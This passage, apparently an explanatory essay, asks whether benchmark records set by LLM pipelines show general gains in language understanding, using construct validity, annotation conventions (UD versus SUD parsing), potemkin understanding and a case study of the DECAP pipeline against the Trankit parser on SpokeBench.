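# Do benchmark records set by LLM pipelines show general gains in language understanding?

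## What is claimed when an LLM pipeline sets a record

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, compare their programs on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of texts, human annotators' answers for those texts (the reference labels, often called the gold standard), and a scoring rule that measures how closely a program's answers match the human ones. For many years, the programs that scored highest on narrow tasks, such as working out a sentence's grammar or finding the names in it, were trained on large numbers of labelled examples of the task. Some recent papers report higher scores for programs that send the text, with instructions, to a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.

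A record set by an LLM pipeline may mean that the new system understands language better than earlier ones did, and that the benchmark is one of the places where this shows. Or it may mean only that the system has become good at reproducing one particular set of labels, or that it had weak competition, in which case little follows for anything else. Authors seldom say which they mean. Schlangen (2019), in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, observed that they routinely announce an improved state of the art on some task without saying what the improvement is progress towards.

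### What goes into a benchmark

One example is SpokeBench, a small benchmark for the grammar of bilingual conversation. Tyagi, Kellert and colleagues built it in *Lost in Speech* (2026) from about 2,800 sentences of English-Spanish conversation in an existing collection. They chose 160 that cover repetitions, fillers such as "uh", unfinished sentences and other habits of speech. Their annotation scheme, the written rules for which labels exist and how annotators apply them, is based on Universal Dependencies (UD), a grammar scheme that dozens of research groups maintain for languages around the world. They added rules for things people do in speech but rarely in writing.

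Seven annotators with linguistic training labelled the sentences, with at least two working on each. Where annotators differed, reviewers separated acceptable variation from error and experts settled the doubtful cases, so that every sentence had one agreed analysis. On a sample of 50 sentences, the annotators' agreement was 0.798 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is respectable for such messy material, but trained people following the same rules still labelled some words differently. Under strict scoring, a system that gives the rejected label for one of those words gets no credit for it.

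Many of the rules in any scheme are conventions, choices that could reasonably have gone the other way. They turn up in all three of the tasks on which LLM systems and older systems most often meet:

- Dependency parsing is the task of finding, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on grammatically (its head) and the name of the relation. In "She slept", "she" depends on "slept" as its subject, and "slept", which depends on nothing, is the root.
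- Coreference resolution is the task of finding expressions that refer to the same thing. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, gives the example "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", where "Robert" and "he" are one person. Porada also finds that the benchmarks for this task rest on competing definitions of coreference.
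- Named entity recognition is the task of marking names and their types. "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich" contains a person, an organisation and a place. In "Munich has approved a new tram line" the city could be a place or a public body, and the guidelines have to pick.

Parsing has two standard scores. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words for which the system finds the right head, and the labelled attachment score (LAS) also requires the right relation label. Entity recognition is scored differently because a system may mark too many names or too few. Precision (P) is the share of the system's output that is right, recall (R) is the share of the reference labels that the system finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the reference contains four names and a system marks five, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3/5, its recall 3/4 and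 its F1 about 67%. Coreference scores are also F1 scores, but with a more complex rule for what counts as a match. LAS becomes an F1 score too when the parser must split the text into words itself, because its word count may then differ from the reference's. Universal Dependencies' *Evaluation* describes that version.

A parser's score and rank can depend on whether the scorer counts any subtypes in UD labels (a relative clause, for example, is a subtype of the clauses that modify nouns). *Extending omnes flores for the EvaLatin 2026 Dependency Parsing Tasks* (Matsuda and Asahara, 2026) reports results both ways for a contest in parsing Latin. On prose, the better of the paper's two systems had an LAS of 83.7 and tied for second place among eight when subtypes were counted. When they were ignored, its LAS was 87.1 and it came fourth.

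### The two kinds of system

A supervised system learns a task from labelled examples. The "traditional" parser in the SpokeBench comparison is Trankit, which starts from a pretrained multilingual network and learns parsing from treebanks, collections of sentences with their parses. Every tree in a treebank follows some scheme, so a supervised parser learns the scheme's conventions together with the grammar, without distinguishing the two. Training examples that follow the same scheme as the test, called in-scheme training data, give the parser a large advantage.

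An LLM pipeline gets its answers by prompting, usually in several steps. Tyagi and colleagues built a four-stage pipeline called DECAP. The first prompt has the model look for repetitions, fillers and similar features of speech. A later one handles contractions and other matters specific to English or Spanish, another assigns heads and relations, and the last finds and repairs impossible structures, such as two words that each depend on the other. Nobody trained any part of DECAP on SpokeBench, but its first stage looks for much the same phenomena that the team listed when designing the benchmark. Trankit, by contrast, was trained only on single-language treebanks. Other pipelines put the annotators' guidelines into the prompt or retrieve labelled sentences similar to the one being analysed, which gives them a small amount of in-scheme data.

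The two kinds overlap. Matsuda and Asahara further trained an LLM, Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on 46 treebanks, so their system is both supervised and built on an LLM. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, mention papers on entity recognition and the related task of relation extraction that describe prompting as generally behind supervised systems, then close the gap with the help of a supervised component in the pipeline.

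A paper that claims the state of the art is claiming that no earlier system has scored higher on the same test under the same rule. Rogers and Luccioni pointed out that the phrase had come to cover two contests, one among models trained for the task and one among models that see a handful of examples in a prompt. In their example, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with prompting on SuperGLUE, a collection of tests, while RoBERTa, an older model trained for the task, scored 84.6. Prompted models have since improved far beyond GPT-3, so those scores are out of date. Their other complaint is less dated. When competing systems learned from different data, readers cannot tell from a leaderboard whether the method or the data produced the higher score.

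### One sentence, two correct parses

The effect of a convention on a score is easiest to see in a simple sentence. "She sat on the chair" has one natural reading, but UD and a related scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), parse it differently.

Under UD, function words attach to content words, so "chair" depends on "sat" and "on" depends on "chair". Universal Dependencies' English guideline *obl* gives the example "They will arrive on Friday", where "on" depends on "Friday". Under SUD, a preposition is the head of its phrase, so "on" depends on "sat" and "chair" depends on "on". The parallel example from SUD is "Peter talked to Mary", where "to" is the head of "to Mary". UD also has separate labels for subjects that are nouns or pronouns and subjects that are clauses, while SUD has a single label for both.

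| Word | UD: head, label | SUD: head, label | Same head | Same head and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | sat, nsubj | sat, subj | yes | no |
| sat | none, root | none, root | yes | yes |
| on | chair, case | sat, comp:obl or mod | no | no |
| the | chair, det | chair, det | yes | yes |
| chair | sat, obl | on, comp:obj | no | no |

A system that produces the perfect SUD parse but is scored against UD gets three heads out of five, a UAS of 60%. Its LAS is 40%, because the subject has the right head but a different label in UD. These figures exclude the full stop. Official UD scoring includes punctuation, which would raise them to 67% and 50%. The SUD label for "on" depends on whether the chair is treated as an argument of sitting or an optional extra, a distinction that SUD marks with *comp:obl* and UD does not make. The choice doesn't affect the score here, since the head of "on" is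 already wrong.

Yet both parses reflect the same understanding of the sentence, that she sat on the chair. In *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies*, Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2018) designed SUD as an alternative that carries the same information as UD, and wrote rules that convert each into the other with little loss. They argue that the preposition governs a phrase like "to Mary" because it determines where the phrase can occur. "Mary slept" is English, but "To Mary slept" is not. The UD project wants parses that look alike across languages, and languages differ more in their function words than in their content words. Finnish, for example, expresses "on the chair" in the single word "tuolilla", using an ending instead of a preposition. The project concedes in *Syntax* that its choice is "at odds with many versions of dependency grammar".

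The effect also appears in measured scores. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) describes a method that derives parses without learning from labelled trees. The same English parses scored 46.4 against UD references and 59.0 against SUD references, on a variant of UAS that ignores which of two linked words is the head.

Parsing scores reflect differences in meaning as well as annotation conventions. In "I talked to my friend in the park", an example from the general Universal Dependencies (UD) documentation for *obl*, "park" depends on "talked" because the talking took place in the park. A reader who thought the phrase identified the friend, the one in the park rather than the one at work, would attach "park" to "friend". This misreading gets one of the eight heads wrong, for a UAS of 87.5%. A flawless reading in SUD notation, scored against UD, gets four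 heads wrong (those of "to", "friend", "in" and "park"), for a UAS of 50%. A rise in UAS may therefore come from better reading or from better knowledge of the annotation scheme, and the total does not show how much each contributed.

### Four claims, and whose gain it is

A paper that reports a record may be making any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
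|---|---|---|
| Score claim | The system has a higher score on this test than its rivals | A scoring error, or an older system with a higher score |
| Task claim | It performs the task better under this annotation scheme | The lead disappears on fresh texts that annotators label by the same rules |
| Transfer claim | It performs the task better across schemes and domains | The lead disappears under another scheme whose rules it has received, or on other kinds of text |
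| Understanding claim | It understands language better in general | There is no lead in other uses of language, such as answering questions about a text |

Moving from the top of the table to the bottom follows an argument that *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) reconstructs from the field's practice. A system needs some set of capabilities, $C_T$, to be good at a task T. Competent speakers have a set of capabilities, $C_L$. If $C_T$ lies within $C_L$, then a system that masters T has mastered part of what speakers can do, and the field has moved towards modelling competent language use.

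Each step can fail. The dataset may represent the task badly, as a set of giraffe photographs would if the task were to describe images in general. A system may also solve the dataset without having the capability. Early programs for answering questions about pictures scored fairly well without using the pictures. Or the system may acquire only as much of the capability as the task requires, with nothing that carries over to other tasks. In 2020, Schlangen found little research on this last possibility. In test theory, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures.

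To score well on a UD test, a system must know that prepositions depend on their nouns. Fluent speakers don't know this, and most could not give a UD parse of the chair sentence. So for parsing, $C_T$ is not contained in $C_L$, and a record partly reflects knowledge that is not part of language competence.

On the other hand, a record set by a pipeline without task training may be better evidence of general ability than the same score from a supervised parser, depending on how the pipeline learned the conventions. Schlangen remarked that a benchmark in this field usually provides both training material and a test, so a good score shows what an algorithm can learn from a dataset, whereas an intelligence test examines a mind that already functions. A pipeline without task training is closer to the person taking the intelligence test. If it knows the scheme from reading the guidelines and applies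 them to new sentences, that takes a fair amount of reading comprehension. The advantage shrinks if the model learned the scheme from UD treebanks in its training data.

When an LLM pipeline sets a record, the gain may belong to the pipeline, meaning the whole arrangement of prompts, guidelines, examples and checks, or to the backbone model, the LLM that answers the prompts. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm, Russakovsky and Lombrozo, treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so anyone who ascribes understanding must specify both. Tyagi and colleagues ran the four stages of DECAP with three backbone models, and its overall LAS on SpokeBench varied widely with the model. It was 6.2 with the smaller of two Llama models from Meta, 28.6 with the larger one and 35.0 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with 2.7 for Trankit.

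The same pipeline thus scores almost 29 points higher with a strong backbone than with a weak one. The contribution of the four stages is harder to determine, because none of the set-ups gave GPT-4.1 the sentence with a single plain instruction. The margin over Trankit also calls for caution, because Trankit scored only 9.4 on tagging parts of speech as well. That is so far below what trained parsers achieve on ordinary text that a mismatch in word splitting may explain some of its deficit.

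How widely a gain applies depends partly on which part of the pipeline produced it. Prompts written for English-Spanish conversation will not improve a summary of a legal contract, but a better backbone model might, since people use the same model for both.

### Understanding, for working purposes

For weighing benchmark results, language understanding can be defined as the ability to work out what a text conveys about the situation it describes and to use that in whatever task comes next. In Porada's minimal example, understanding "Robert woke up" requires inferring that there is a person called Robert and that he woke up. The definition concerns what a system can do and leaves open what happens inside it.

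Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, distinguish shallow from deep language understanding. Shallow understanding consists of recognising words, parsing the sentence and composing an approximate meaning from the parts. Deep understanding requires a mental model of the situation, including its people, places and objects, and they propose that in the human brain it depends on regions outside the language system. For example, a reader of "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another" may wonder whether he scrapes it off with a knife or presses the pieces together, which a dependency parse doesn't record. Parsing is part of shallow understanding under this distinction, so a parsing record bears on deep understanding only indirectly.

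Philosophers and cognitive scientists dispute nearly all of this. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts ability-based accounts, on which success on benchmarks can amount to understanding, with model-based accounts, on which even a high-scoring system lacks understanding unless it has suitable internal representations. Some of the dispute has moved to the models' inner workings. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that studies of these make it increasingly hard to claim that LLMs merely imitate linguistic patterns. Chen and colleagues write more cautiously that LLMs "appear to possess some understanding of language".

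*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) bears directly on the step from a single record to general understanding, because it rejects the assumption that a system's understanding of a subject sits in one place and reliably shows in every ability that depends on it. People tend to work that way, or at least teachers assume they do when they infer a pupil's grasp of a topic from a few exam questions. If LLMs do not, a model's excellent parsing is weak evidence that it will follow an argument, and a failure to follow the argument does not show that it parsed without understanding.

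## Theory: what a score must satisfy to count as evidence of understanding

Psychologists had to decide what a narrow test reveals about a general ability long before anyone tested a language model. Someone who gives a child an intelligence test sees only the answers to a few dozen questions and has to infer the child's intelligence from them. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members explained the committee's main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). They define a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety or reading ability, that a test is supposed to reflect but that nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity to the degree that it reflects the construct.

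No single outside measure can settle whether a score is evidence of understanding, because that measure may also be flawed. In a hypothetical example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Further studies find that X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which should correlate with a measure of ambition. Each result tests a prediction from the theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of such predictions a nomological network.

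Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. On this view, the same LAS can support the claim that a system parses well under UD while giving almost no support to the claim that it understands English. Messick also described two ways an interpretation can go wrong: the test may cover too little of the construct, or something other than the construct may raise or lower the scores. For instance, a pianist who has already practised the piece in a sight-reading exam gets a mark that overstates their sight-reading ability.

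### Four kinds of evidence, applied to parsing and coreference

A test has content validity if its items fairly sample the whole range of behaviour the tester is interested in. SpokeBench has good content validity for the repetitions and broken-off sentences of bilingual speech, because its makers picked sentences to cover them. That selection also makes it a poor sample of bilingual conversation in general. Coreference benchmarks differ in the range they cover. Porada recounts that the early ACE evaluations covered only mentions of people, organisations, places and facilities, whereas OntoNotes, for years the standard benchmark, covers almost any noun phrase and some verbs.

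The scoring rule also matters for content. Researchers usually average three coreference formulas into one score, though Porada finds no empirical motivation for this. One of the three, MUC, counts links between mentions. If three expressions refer to the same airman and a system joins only two of them, it has found one of the two links needed, so its recall is 50%. MUC gives the same credit for a link that can be made by picking the nearest noun as for one that requires knowledge of the world.

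Convergent validity is agreement between different tests that are meant to measure the same ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that scores on every test depend on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. In the 1934 data on schoolchildren that they reanalysed, the use of classmates' ratings evidently influenced the scores more than courtesy did. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test.

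A parsing score likewise reflects both a system's grammatical analysis and the annotation scheme used, such as UD. Two UD treebanks share a method, so a system that does well on both has shown mainly that its score is reliable. If the system also did well on plain-English questions about who talked to whom and where, that would be stronger evidence. Porada finds that even benchmarks for coreference alone can rank the same models differently.

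Discriminant validity requires a test to correlate weakly with tests of other things. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.29 and 0.48 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was little reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate ability. A parsing score would fail in the same way if, across many systems, it correlated more strongly with knowledge of the UD guidelines than with reading comprehension. This is hard to check by eye because a strong language model tends to do well on everything, but researchers can try to separate the influences by fitting statistical models to many scores.

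A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast some later result that people care about. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can arrange blocks, but that a block test may predict something the employer does care about. For a parser, the later result might be how accurately the same system identifies which company bought which in news reports. Even if test scores predict that result across ordinary systems, they may not predict it for a pipeline that its makers tuned to the test.

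Cronbach and Meehl report the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's view that a test is a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves both pupils' test scores and their schoolwork, and a poor one if it improves only the scores. This reasoning also applies to tuning LLM pipelines, which get both kinds of coaching. DECAP's score on SpokeBench rose steeply with the strength of its backbone model, and stronger models are also better at most other language tasks. This is some evidence that SpokeBench scores reflect general ability. Instructions on how to label an English contraction are more like coaching that raises only test scores.

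### How well benchmarks meet these demands

Few benchmark papers supply this sort of evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues, in *Measuring what Matters* (November 2025), started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each.

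| Shortcoming | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A definition, but a contested one | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 46.6% |
| No comparison with other benchmarks for something similar | 64.8% |
| No comparison with human performance | 67.6% |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% |

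These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that two experts reviewed, agreement was 0.524 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. But the larger gaps are too wide for this disagreement to matter much. Almost two thirds of the papers lack the simplest form of convergent evidence, and five in six give readers no way to tell whether a lead is due to chance. About four in five use exact matching for at least part of their scoring, which marks a defensible answer wrong if it differs from the reference.

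The review covers benchmarks that researchers built for language models in recent years. This excludes OntoNotes and many of the other tests used to compare pipelines with supervised systems, because they are too old. The figures are therefore evidence about the habits of the research community that publishes the records, but provide little evidence about any particular parsing test.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, sample items representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify their claim that the benchmark is valid. Measuring only the phenomenon is especially hard in parsing, because a system must also produce a long table in an exact format. They suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries. They also advise checking whether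 failures come from the ability being tested or from something unrelated. For a parser, that means separating misreadings from departures from convention.

### When the test was built for people

Psychologists validate their tests on people, and that validation may not hold for a machine. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists who study language models, Lin (2027) follows the psychologist Denny Borsboom in holding that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the test-taker and changes in it cause changes in the score. Lin cites models that agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. In other studies, trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or a new order of examples, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, so something other than the attribute was clearly affecting the score.

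Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (June 2025), turn the worry into a formal argument. It runs as follows.

1. To understand a concept, such as the haiku, is to judge correctly every text to which it applies or fails to apply. Let $X$ be the set of relevant texts. An interpretation is a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each text as valid or not, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation.
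2. Nobody can test a person on all of $X$, so examiners use a small set of questions, $S$.
3. People misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. Let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might hold.
4. A good exam exploits this. It is a "keystone", a minimal set $S$ such that anyone whose interpretation belongs to $F_h$ and agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ must have the correct interpretation.
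5. Language models may hold interpretations, $F_l$, that no person would hold. One of these could agree with $f^*$ on every question in $S$ and still be wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.
6. A keystone for people is therefore a valid test for models if $F_l = F_h$, that is, if models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

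The argument is sound, but the condition in its last step is stronger than necessary. It is enough that every mistaken interpretation a model might hold produces at least one wrong answer in $S$. The exam would then detect a model's misconceptions even if they were nothing like a human's. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often models pass the exam and then fail elsewhere.

The first of the paper's two procedures uses a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to recognise examples of each concept, produce new ones, and edit texts so that they became examples or stopped being examples. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model answers wrongly after defining the concept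 correctly. It averaged 0.55 for recognising, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the recognition figure so that guessing would give a rate of 1, so about 28% of those answers were wrong.

The second procedure needs no human grader. After a model answered an exam-style question correctly, it wrote five related questions and answered them, sometimes with a deliberate mistake, and then graded the answers in a separate prompt. It failed when its grade didn't match whether the answer was meant to be correct. The average failure rate, again doubled, was 0.62. The paper calls this a lower bound because a model may also approve its own unintended mistakes, which the procedure doesn't count.

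The main objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues report mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but give no human error rate on the same tasks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, raises this objection but partly concedes the paper's point, guessing that people would not fail 20 to 30% of the time. The post's table lists the three rates as 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20, each half the paper's figure, so it is uncertain whether 40% of the produced and edited examples were really wrong.

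Some of the tasks also measure more than understanding of the concept. A literary example had to keep to a set theme, follow a stylistic rule and include a given word. Many of the psychology questions were about whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a certain bias. The reference answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so a model that agreed with the minority counted as not understanding the bias.

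When the paper's exam required several correct recognition answers as well as a definition, performance on further questions improved only modestly. This is a fair reply to the further objection that a definition alone is a weak exam.

The paper's measures don't agree well with each other, either. Alongside the two procedures, it tested whether models recognised their own examples of a concept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second worst of nine models on that test, with an incoherence score of 0.61 where guessing would give 1, yet it had the lowest potemkin rate under the self-grading procedure, 0.36. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most coherent, at 0.03, but had a potemkin rate of 0.66. Some disagreement is expected because the two tests used different questions, but by Campbell and Fiske's standard it is still a reason to doubt that both measure the same failing, potemkin understanding. The models date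 from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current models.

The logical point holds despite these objections, and it applies to parsing. A linguistics student who correctly attaches "in the park" to "talked" has almost certainly understood the sentence, because people have no other way of getting such things right. A supervised parser can produce the same tree, but hardly anyone takes that as evidence that it understands the sentence. When an LLM pipeline produces the tree, we therefore need separate evidence of understanding. The argument doesn't undermine more modest claims. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a system that scores 95% on one random sample of questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source.

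### Competence and performance

A score records what a system did on one occasion under particular conditions. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished such performance from competence, the underlying knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare machines with humans should make the same distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They have some grasp of falling but lack the motor control to show it. A fairer test can also confirm that competence is missing. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught one sign language, but it never mastered the grammar.

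A low parsing score may also hide ability. A system that splits words differently from the reference, or returns a flawless SUD tree to a UD scorer, loses points for reasons unrelated to how well it understands the text. Porada mentions a study in which prompted models scored poorly on standard benchmarks, although manual inspection suggested that they resolved many references correctly. Similarly, the very low SpokeBench score of Trankit, a supervised system, is a poor guide to what it has learned about English or Spanish grammar.

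A program may not need to understand language to get a high score. In 1978 the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs showed that simple rules, such as choosing a noun close to the pronoun in the sentence structure, find the right referent for many pronouns. A program that used only such rules would score fairly well on a benchmark full of those pronouns without understanding the text.

People also tend to judge other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses this bias, which is called anthropofabulation. SpokeBench's own annotators often disagreed, so a model that scores below 100% there may be doing no worse than they did.

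### Where a difference in scores comes from

When a pipeline outscores a supervised system, at least six things may have contributed.

| Source | How it can favour the pipeline | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Task ability | It more often works out how the words or references in a text relate | See whether the lead survives all the checks below |
| Fit to conventions | Its prompts or examples convey the scheme's arbitrary choices | Compare the systems under another scheme, with the rules supplied to both |
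| Handicap of the comparison system | The rival has an older network, unsuitable training data or mismatched word splitting | Rerun the rival with equal resources |
| Contamination | The backbone model met the test sentences or their labels in training | Use texts written after its training ended |
| Selection of the best run | The team tried many prompts on the test and reported the best | Choose the prompt on separate data, then test once |
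| Chance | The test sentences happen to suit it | Report confidence intervals and repeated runs |

As rough bookkeeping, the difference $D$ is a sum:

$$D = D_{\text{ability}} + D_{\text{convention}} + D_{\text{handicap}} + D_{\text{contamination}} + D_{\text{selection}} + D_{\text{chance}}$$

The parts overlap. A model that reads better also learns more from annotation guidelines, so some of its fit to conventions comes from ability. Any term can also be negative, and the convention term probably is for a pipeline without in-scheme training data. If such a pipeline still wins, and contamination doesn't explain the win, its advantage in ability is probably larger than its lead.

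The comparison system can be at a large disadvantage. When Porada reran five coreference systems, holding the underlying language model and other factors constant, most but not all of the improvement reported over five years disappeared. The newer systems had gained mostly from newer language models, and less from the coreference methods that the papers presented as their contribution. The steps that an LLM pipeline adds around its backbone model may likewise account for little of its improvement.

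Contamination is hard to rule out for public benchmarks, and roughly two in five of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse older material. They discuss GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. When researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, models did markedly worse on them. A benchmark can also become weaker evidence without any contamination. If hundreds of teams keep the methods that happen to do well on it, those methods will suit that benchmark in particular.

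Selection within a single paper is easier to quantify. Suppose ten versions of a prompt are equally good, and their measured LAS varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will on average score about 1.5 points above its true level. Sampling error on a small test is of similar size. For a parser that gets 85% of 1,000 words right, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and more in practice, because one wrong attachment often causes another. Selection or chance could therefore account for a record set by only a point or two. DECAP's lead over Trankit is far too large for either to explain, but a handicap on Trankit's side could explain it.

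### How much a win should change anyone's mind

A general capability gain is an improvement that also appears on other language tasks, schemes and domains for which nobody tuned the system. A benchmark win is evidence for such a gain to the extent that it would be less likely without one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{win})}{P(\text{no gain} \mid \text{win})} = \frac{P(\text{gain})}{P(\text{no gain})} \times \frac{P(\text{win} \mid \text{gain})}{P(\text{win} \mid \text{no gain})}$$

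Suppose, for illustration, that a pipeline with a general gain would win with probability 0.9, and that one without it would win with probability 0.6 because of the other sources in the table. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a win should raise a reader's belief in the gain from 50% to only 60%. A defeat would be more informative. Its probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, so it would lower the same reader's belief from 50% to 20%. But teams are less likely to publish defeats, so readers who see only the wins should give them even less weight.

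A better comparison makes a win stronger evidence of a general gain, mainly by lowering the 0.6 chance of winning without one. Suppose a pipeline with no in-scheme training data is compared, on newly written text, with a strong supervised parser that has plenty. If the pipeline's chance of winning is 0.8 with a general gain and 0.2 without one (again invented numbers), a win raises the probability of a general gain from 50% to 80%.

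Evidence from independent wins also accumulates. Five such wins, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 50% probability to about 88%. If all five come from UD treebanks, or from contests with the same outdated rival, they share any flaws in that source or comparison and may provide little more evidence than one win. Campbell and Fiske advise measuring a trait by methods as different as possible for the same reason.

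### Whether behaviour is enough

The calculation needs a hypothesis that goes beyond the observed score, and some psychologists of the 1950s distrusted such hypotheses. Cronbach and Meehl quote Anne Anastasi, who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond the specific criterion it predicts. Applied to language, this attitude leads to the view that understanding is only doing well on enough tasks of the right kind. On that view, once people know how a system behaves across all of those tasks, there is nothing further to find out about its understanding.

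Cronbach and Meehl replied that an inference from a pattern of correlations is ordinary induction. A counsellor has to predict how someone will act in situations no study has covered, which requires a general notion such as anxiety. Even a construct that only summarises a cluster of behaviours implies something about behaviours nobody has observed, and can be wrong. So even a strict behaviourist has to ask whether parsing belongs to the same cluster as following an argument.

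The opposing view is that no amount of good behaviour on text is enough to show understanding. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form, meaning the text itself without what it is about, "has a priori no way to learn meaning". This amounts to setting the prior probability that such a system understands at zero, so no number of benchmark wins can raise it. The paper won a prize at a leading conference and started a long debate, in which *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the subject, finds "sometimes outright confusion". The argument fits current systems less neatly than those of 2020, since many now learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers as well as from text.

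Bender and Koller's argument is about whether a system's success counts as understanding, and it does not rule out a general gain in capability. Someone who accepts the argument can still agree that one system parses, resolves pronouns and answers questions better than another, and ask whether a record parsing score is a sign of that broader improvement.

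## System papers: where a winning pipeline's points come from

DECAP, running on GPT-4.1, beat the trained parser Trankit by 32 points of LAS on SpokeBench. Tyagi and colleagues published the pipeline's prompts, the annotation rules and the scores for each kind of sentence, so readers can trace some of those points to their sources.

### DECAP against Trankit

One of the paper's examples, "Entonces then I won't I won't buy anything uh" ("entonces" is Spanish for "then"), illustrates the four stages. The first prompt marks the repetition, the discourse marker and the filler "uh", and the second splits each "won't" into two words. The third assigns heads and relations but must keep the first stage's markings. If the fourth stage finds a loop, it attaches the word with the lowest confidence to the root.

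These prompts contain many of SpokeBench's annotation rules. The third tells the model to follow the rules of the "Miami Gold Subset", named after the Miami Corpus that the sentences come from, and to use only labels from an approved list. Some of the rules differ from ordinary UD. A fixed expression such as "pitta bread" gets an extra row with a decimal number, which carries the labels, while the rows for "pitta" and "bread" stay blank. "Don't" is split into "do" and "not", which increases the number of every later word by one. Trankit was trained on treebanks without these rules and was not given them afterwards.

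Trankit scored only 9.4 for parts of speech overall and 2.3 on sentences with fillers, which suggests that something besides grammar went wrong. A program that labeled every word a pronoun would probably do about as well. *Parsing the Switch* (Kellert, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same group, includes a table of earlier results in which older taggers got 80 to 85% of the parts of speech right on mixed Spanish and English.

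The most likely explanation, inferred from the scores and the rules, is that Trankit's words did not line up with the reference's. The reference splits "I don't know" into four numbered words, I (1), do (2), not (3) and know (4). A parser that keeps "don't" whole has only three, so "know" is number 3. If the scorer compares the two row by row, it marks every head wrong. Even if the parser correctly attaches "I" to "know", it gives the head as 3, while the reference gives 4.

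An earlier version of the paper makes this more plausible. That version had 126 sentences instead of 160 and included three parsers built with Stanza, another trained toolkit. Their LAS was between 15 and 18, and the multilingual parser scored 53 for parts of speech. On Flex-UD, a more lenient metric that the team designed, the same parser scored 11.7 for parts of speech. Its scores for numbering, heads and relations were almost the same, at 12.4, 11.6 and 11.7, and on some kinds of sentence all four were identical. We would expect this if a word with the wrong number also lost its credit for everything else. If an LAS of 18 is closer to what a trained parser can do on this material, DECAP's lead shrinks from 32 points to about 17. This figure is rough because the two versions use different sets of sentences.

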